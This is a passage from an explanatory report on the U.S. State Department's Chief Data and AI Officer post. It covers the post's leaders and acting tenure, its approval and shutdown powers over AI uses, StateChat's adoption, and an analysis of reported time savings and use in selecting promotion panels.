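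Berntsen thought the department's approach to risk should depend on the type of work. He believed State should get much closer to the standard of private companies in personnel services, IT and performance management. He accepted that the department would have to test more, involve more lawyers and go more slowly with passports, visas and foreign aid, because no other organization can make those decisions and they affect people's rights.

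The division explains why the Center could promote chatbots while the passport office used no AI. But some work fits both categories. Declassification resembles office administration, and using AI for it saves staff time, but a mistake can expose a secret. For such tasks, the harm an error could do is a better guide than whether private companies do something similar.

Berntsen called himself an outlier on transparency. He wanted the department to share more information internally and air policy disagreements more openly. He argued that openness also favors the United States abroad because some of its adversaries depend more on secrecy. He and Schneider both cited the Biden administration's release of intelligence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Political leaders made that decision, which was well outside the Center's remit, but the example helps explain why he cared so much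 about getting data out of individual bureaus.

### Amy Ritualo

Ritualo joined State in 2022 and became deputy in 2024, probably as Berntsen's replacement. Like Graviss, she came from USCIS. There she managed the models the agency used to forecast its workload and allocate staff, and its statistics on immigration benefits, according to *Amy Ritualo*, a speaker biography from INSA, an association of intelligence professionals. As deputy she was also State's statistical official.

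Ritualo made her fullest public remarks at a conference in Washington on April 14, 2026, about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks instead of answering one question at a time. She said State was "at an exploration stage" with them, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Earlier that year Kelly Fletcher, the CIO, had said that State was poised to "roll out agentic AI". Both officials wanted agents to reduce paperwork, but Ritualo sounded less hurried.

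She gave the example of diplomats moving to a new post. Thousands of them do this every two or three years, many with children who need schools and some with dogs or cats. Each move involves many steps across dozens of State's computer systems, and an agent could coordinate those steps.

Ritualo attached two conditions. Employees must understand that they are responsible for whatever an agent does for them, and the department must be able to monitor what an agent decides and why. The first condition would be unfair without the second, because an employee can hardly answer for a wrong entry in one of dozens of systems without some way to see that the agent made it.

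Speaking to an audience in 2026 as head of the office, she also ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions, though they might be used to stress-test a policy before officials adopt it. Two years earlier, Berntsen had treated AI diplomats as a question for his grandchildren.

### How long an acting official can stay

On October 19, 2026, about 21 months after Ritualo took over, GovCIO Media still listed her as acting. DeGarmo had been acting for about a year and a half. Together, the two have run the post in an acting capacity for more than three of its roughly seven years.

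The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 does not limit how long Ritualo can serve in an acting role, because it covers only posts that the president fills with the Senate's consent, and neither of the two jobs she holds is one of them. For the posts it covers, the act generally allows an acting official 210 days, or 300 if the vacancy arises at the start of a new administration. Under those limits, Ritualo's time would have run out by the end of 2025.

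Civil service rules are a weaker constraint. An agency can temporarily assign, or "detail", one of its own employees to an SES post for up to 120 days at a time, and it can renew the detail. If the employee is not already in the SES, the agency generally has to hold a competition before extending the detail beyond 240 days. Whether this requirement affected Ritualo depends on her rank and on how State arranged the assignment. Even where it applies, it doesn't force the agency to make a permanent appointment.

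Congress set no deadline for filling the AI post either, so State can probably keep an acting officer indefinitely if it follows the personnel rules. An acting officer has the same duties, but may find it harder to win a long dispute with a bureau whose leaders expect someone else in the job soon.

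## How the post works: internal rules and usage figures

The 2023 statute gave State's AI officer no power to stop a bureau from using AI, but the department's own rules went further. In *Department of State Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, Graviss (2024) described a process in which the officer approves the riskiest uses and can order a bureau to end one. He wrote the plan in September 2024 to show how State would meet the Biden White House's requirements. Much of it is in the future tense because the department was still drafting its detailed guidance on risky uses. The plan is therefore better evidence of the powers State meant to give the officer than of how anyone used them.

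### The committees

The Enterprise Governance Board is the most senior of the three committees. It has nine voting members: the two deputy secretaries, the six under secretaries and a representative of the Secretary. The Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources chairs it. The CDAO is vice chair when the board meets on AI, but is not one of the nine and so apparently has no vote.

The CDAO has more control over the Enterprise Data and AI Council, which issues department-wide AI policy and standards. The CDAO chairs the council, and its members are mostly officials one or two ranks below an assistant secretary. It is the former Enterprise Data Council with AI added, and a State Department page from March 2023 still used the earlier name.

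The AI Steering Committee does the more detailed work of identifying risks and monitoring projects. Its 18 voting offices include Consular Affairs, the legal office, and the personnel and intelligence bureaus, but none of the regional bureaus that manage relations with particular countries.

### One AI use, step by step

Suppose that Consular Affairs wants a model to read visa applications and flag possible fraud for a human officer to check. (This example is imaginary. The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024), its public list of real uses, includes humbler tools, such as a bot that enters data into a federal procurement system.)

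The bureau would first have to check whether a tool the department already owned could do the job. If it needed a new product, both the Center for Analytics and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology would have to approve it. This gave the Center a say over AI purchases, a power the statute had not given its head.

The visa model could affect applicants' rights, so the "use case owner" (whoever is responsible for it in the bureau) would need the CDAO's approval before using it. The owner would also have to put OMB's minimum safeguards in place. If the owner asked to skip one, the CDAO would review the waiver and report it.

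The owner would certify every year that the model still complied. The CDAO would check the model's inventory entry with the owner, get clearance from the department's leaders and publish the entry. State also collects information on uses exempt from individual listing, including those in national security systems, but reports them only as totals.

If Consular Affairs later extended the model from tourist visas to student visas, that could count as a significant change, which would require the owner to report again on compliance. An independent review might follow. If it found that the model flagged applicants from one country far more often than the actual rate of fraud justified, the CDAO or the steering committee could judge the model non-compliant, and the owner would then have to shut it down. The owner could restart it only with a compliance plan that the Center had approved.

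This veto is real but depends on the bureaus' cooperation. The CDAO learns of most uses from their owners, who must also turn off the models themselves. The department has more control over shared tools, since it can withdraw a product's approval for everyone at once. Graviss described no way for a bureau to appeal, though the governance board would be the obvious place to do so.

The trade publication Biometric Update noted that the plan did not specifically address the department's use of biometrics, a gap that matters for visas. A face-matching system would have to go through the same general process as any other AI that might affect people's rights.

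### The Responsible AI Official

The Responsible AI Official (RAIO) does much of the checking that the CDAO's decisions depend on. Under the department's October 2023 AI strategy, excerpted by OrangeSlices AI, the RAIO maintains the inventory for the CDAO and defines, under the CDAO's direction, which uses affect rights or safety. The RAIO also conducts internal reviews and co-chairs the steering committee with the department's chief information security officer, who works for the CIO.

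The RAIO would help determine whether the visa model needed special approval and might later review how it worked. The CDAO would decide whether Consular Affairs could use the model.

The RAIO is not independent of the CDAO, which matters most when the Center reviews its own products. The Center built StateChat, so the official responsible for checking AI works for the office with the most reason to want StateChat to succeed. According to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the department also had specialists in independent testing assess the chatbot against ten categories of risk, and a team from Diplomatic Security test its defenses. Diplomatic Security's testing is more reassuring because it is a separate bureau.

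### New rules and a new strategy

The process in the 2024 plan responded to a memorandum that the White House has since replaced. The new memorandum, M-25-21, has a single category, "high-impact AI", for uses that could have significant effects. OMB still requires agencies to be able to suspend such a use when it performs badly, and to end it if they cannot reduce the risk properly. The basis for the CDAO's strongest power therefore remains, although State's steps for using it may have changed. The department's plan for the new memorandum is dated September 30, 2025, according to a list kept by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

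The State Department's standing rules on AI are in chapter 20 FAM 201 of its *Foreign Affairs Manual*, in a volume now called "Data and Artificial Intelligence". The department first issued the chapter in 2023. As of Graviss's 2024 plan, department policy required a person to review all generative AI output for accuracy and appropriateness, regardless of audience.

The department also released a new strategy on September 30, 2025. The 2023 strategy had covered only AI and looked two years ahead. It made the CDAO responsible for coordinating AI policy, helping to speed up the purchase of AI tools, guiding the hiring of data specialists and directing the RAIO.

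The 2025 strategy combines data and AI, as the officer's title already did. *State Department Releases 2026 AI Plan to Advance American First Foreign Policy* (Seldon) describes a three-year strategy with two goals, one for diplomacy and one for the technology behind it, and an internal plan to set milestones. MeriTalk reported that the strategy also set out a registry of AI risks, a dashboard to track progress and an AI investment management group to prevent duplicate spending. Neither article mentions the CDAO, nor does *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy* (Werner, 2025). The investment group could increase or reduce the officer's influence over purchases, depending on who runs it.

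The older strategy also helps date the change in the officer's title. Graviss dated its release to October 2023, and it already refers to the CDAO, so State was probably using the title before Biden's order at the end of that month. But like the order, the strategy addresses AI that affects rights and safety, and the department may have revised the text shortly before releasing it.

### The move into Diplomatic Technology

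In September 2024 the Center was still in the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions. In April 2025 FedScoop reported that an internal message described plans to consolidate information technology in the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. The department's new organization chart was labeled "as of July 1, 2025".

The Center probably moved as part of that reorganization. The State Department's *Bureau of Diplomatic Technology (DT)* (2025), a chapter of the manual dated May 2, does not list the Center among the seven units under the bureau's second-ranking official. By July 2026, the department's playbook placed the Center in the bureau. The manual may lag behind actual changes, so the Center could have moved before May 2.

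The playbook's account of StateChat shows why the Center needed the bureau, though the playbook does not argue for the move. Getting security clearance for the chatbot took about a year of close work with cybersecurity staff. Without that clearance, employees could not have used it with sensitive material such as cables, and it would have been much less useful. The bureau also had its own data unit, which set data management policies and maintained the department's data catalog, work that overlaps with a chief data officer's.

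Congress took a different view in section 5174 of the December 2025 act, which favors giving the CDAO, like the CIO, a direct line to the Deputy Secretary. In practice the CIO is in a much stronger position, because the CIO ranks with an assistant secretary, reports directly to the Secretary on legal duties for information technology, and approves the department's technology budget and purchasing plans. The move also weakened a check in the 2024 rules, which required a new AI product to have approval from both the Center and Diplomatic Technology, then separate organizations. If State kept that rule, both approvals now come from inside the CIO's bureau. The steering committee's two co-chairs would also both be in that bureau.

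### Data officers in the bureaus

Bureau Chief Data Officers, who report to their own bureaus' leaders, are supposed to help put the CDAO's policies into effect in the rest of the department. The program started in 2022, before Congress required it, and the department set a goal of 52 officers within five years, according to FedScoop's *State Department aims for total of 52 bureau chief data officers*.

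Graviss counted 15 as of September 1, 2024. At the pace of those first two years or so, State would need roughly five to seven more years to add the remaining 37. His count predates the 2025 reorganization, so it is a poor guide to the current number.

According to the State Department, Graviss led one of its official goals, which was to double the number of its data experts in the United States by September 30, 2025. More than a year before Congress authorized a data program for diplomatic posts, the Center had also written a standard job description that embassies could use to hire data scientists locally.

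### StateChat's reach

The department started StateChat with about 150 testers in 2024 and expanded access to 8,000 people over the next five months. The 2025 strategy put the number at more than 45,000. By June 2026 it was over 62,000, and employees at 98 percent of diplomatic posts had adopted the tool, according to MeriTalk.

The 98 percent figure is a share of posts, not employees. With a workforce of about 80,000, 62,000 users would be about 78 percent, which is still very high for a tool that was two years old. But the total may include people who tried StateChat only once, and it doesn't separate occasional users from people who rely on it every day.

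Training has not quite kept up with use. In October 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that roughly 55,000 employees had been trained in generative AI, so at least several thousand StateChat users had not been. Those users are still supposed to check the chatbot's output.

### How much time it saves

The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies, put $18.2 million into the State Department's generative AI project. According to the fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, users report saving an average of two hours a week, and the tool saves 20,000 hours a week "across top use cases". The fund projects savings of nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million.

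These figures are far apart when converted to the same units, assuming 62,000 users and a 52-week year:

| Published figure | Hours saved per week | Hours saved per year | Weekly saving per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports | 124,000 | 6.4 million | 2 hours |
| Top use cases | 20,000 | 1 million | 19 minutes |
| Projection for 2026 | 38,000 | 2 million | 37 minutes |

The lower two figures could both be right. The 20,000 hours cover only the most common uses, and the projection may include the rest or allow for growth during the year. Alternatively, the 20,000 figure may be old. It is exactly what 10,000 people would save at two hours each, and StateChat had about 10,000 users soon after its 2024 launch, according to GovCIO's *Agencies Tackle Data Challenges in Preparation for AI*.

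The two-hour average is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If it applied to every user, the yearly total would be more than three times the projection. The people who answered probably used StateChat more than other users did. An early survey about which features to build drew about 800 responses, when StateChat had at most 8,000 users, and the department also interviewed its keenest users. Gathering feedback this way makes sense for improving a product, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much time the average employee saves.

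The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, which is close to the two hours diplomats reported. Both figures are self-reported, so the match suggests that diplomats feel about the same benefit as other workers. It doesn't show whether they subtracted the time spent checking and correcting drafts.

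The projection is the most plausible of the three, but it is still an estimate. The $94 million figure is based on a value of about $47 for each hour saved, and the department only gets that value if employees do something useful with the time. A better test would be to compare how long similar employees take to write a cable with and without StateChat, and have experienced officers grade the cables without knowing which were written with it.

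Savings are easier to check for narrower projects. In one earlier campaign, the Center used AI to digitize, translate and extract data from more than 115,000 documents, many of them needed to account for the department's leases. The department estimated that this saved 76,500 hours, or about 40 minutes a document. An auditor could test that estimate by timing staff as they process a few dozen documents by hand.

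### Choosing promotion panels

StateChat's most sensitive known use involves promotions. In June 2025 the department told staff by cable that it would use the chatbot to help choose the members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). The people on these boards would still review Foreign Service employees each year and decide whether to promote them.

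That distinction makes the use less alarming, but a board's membership can still affect who gets promoted, and an officer who narrowly misses out may reasonably ask how the department chose the panel. If the task is to find available officers of the right rank and specialty, an ordinary database search would return the same list every time and leave a clear record of the criteria, while a chatbot may give different lists for the same request. If the task involves judging who would be a good panelist, the case for special safeguards is much stronger.

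The rule on human review should apply either way. A reviewer who saw only the final list would catch a plainly unqualified panelist but wouldn't know which suitable officers the chatbot had left out. The department could easily fix this by having StateChat find everyone eligible and then drawing names at random.

### Outside review

Most of this evidence comes from the department or from the fund that paid for StateChat, so outside checks matter. *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025), a Stanford University white paper, examined whether 266 federal agencies had appointed AI officers, published compliance plans and requested money to carry them out. Earlier studies of federal AI rules had found "weak and inconsistent implementation". State did the first two, as Graviss held the post and his plan was published in September 2024. But these criteria don't measure whether an agency has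 ever refused or stopped an AI use.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and State's inspector general can examine the post more closely because they can ask for internal records. For the CDAO, the most useful records would be the approvals, waivers and shutdown orders that the 2024 plan called for. Under the manual's May 2025 chapter, an office in Diplomatic Technology coordinates the bureau's dealings with both auditors on the CIO's behalf. Since the Center is now part of that bureau, an audit of its work would probably go through the CIO's staff.
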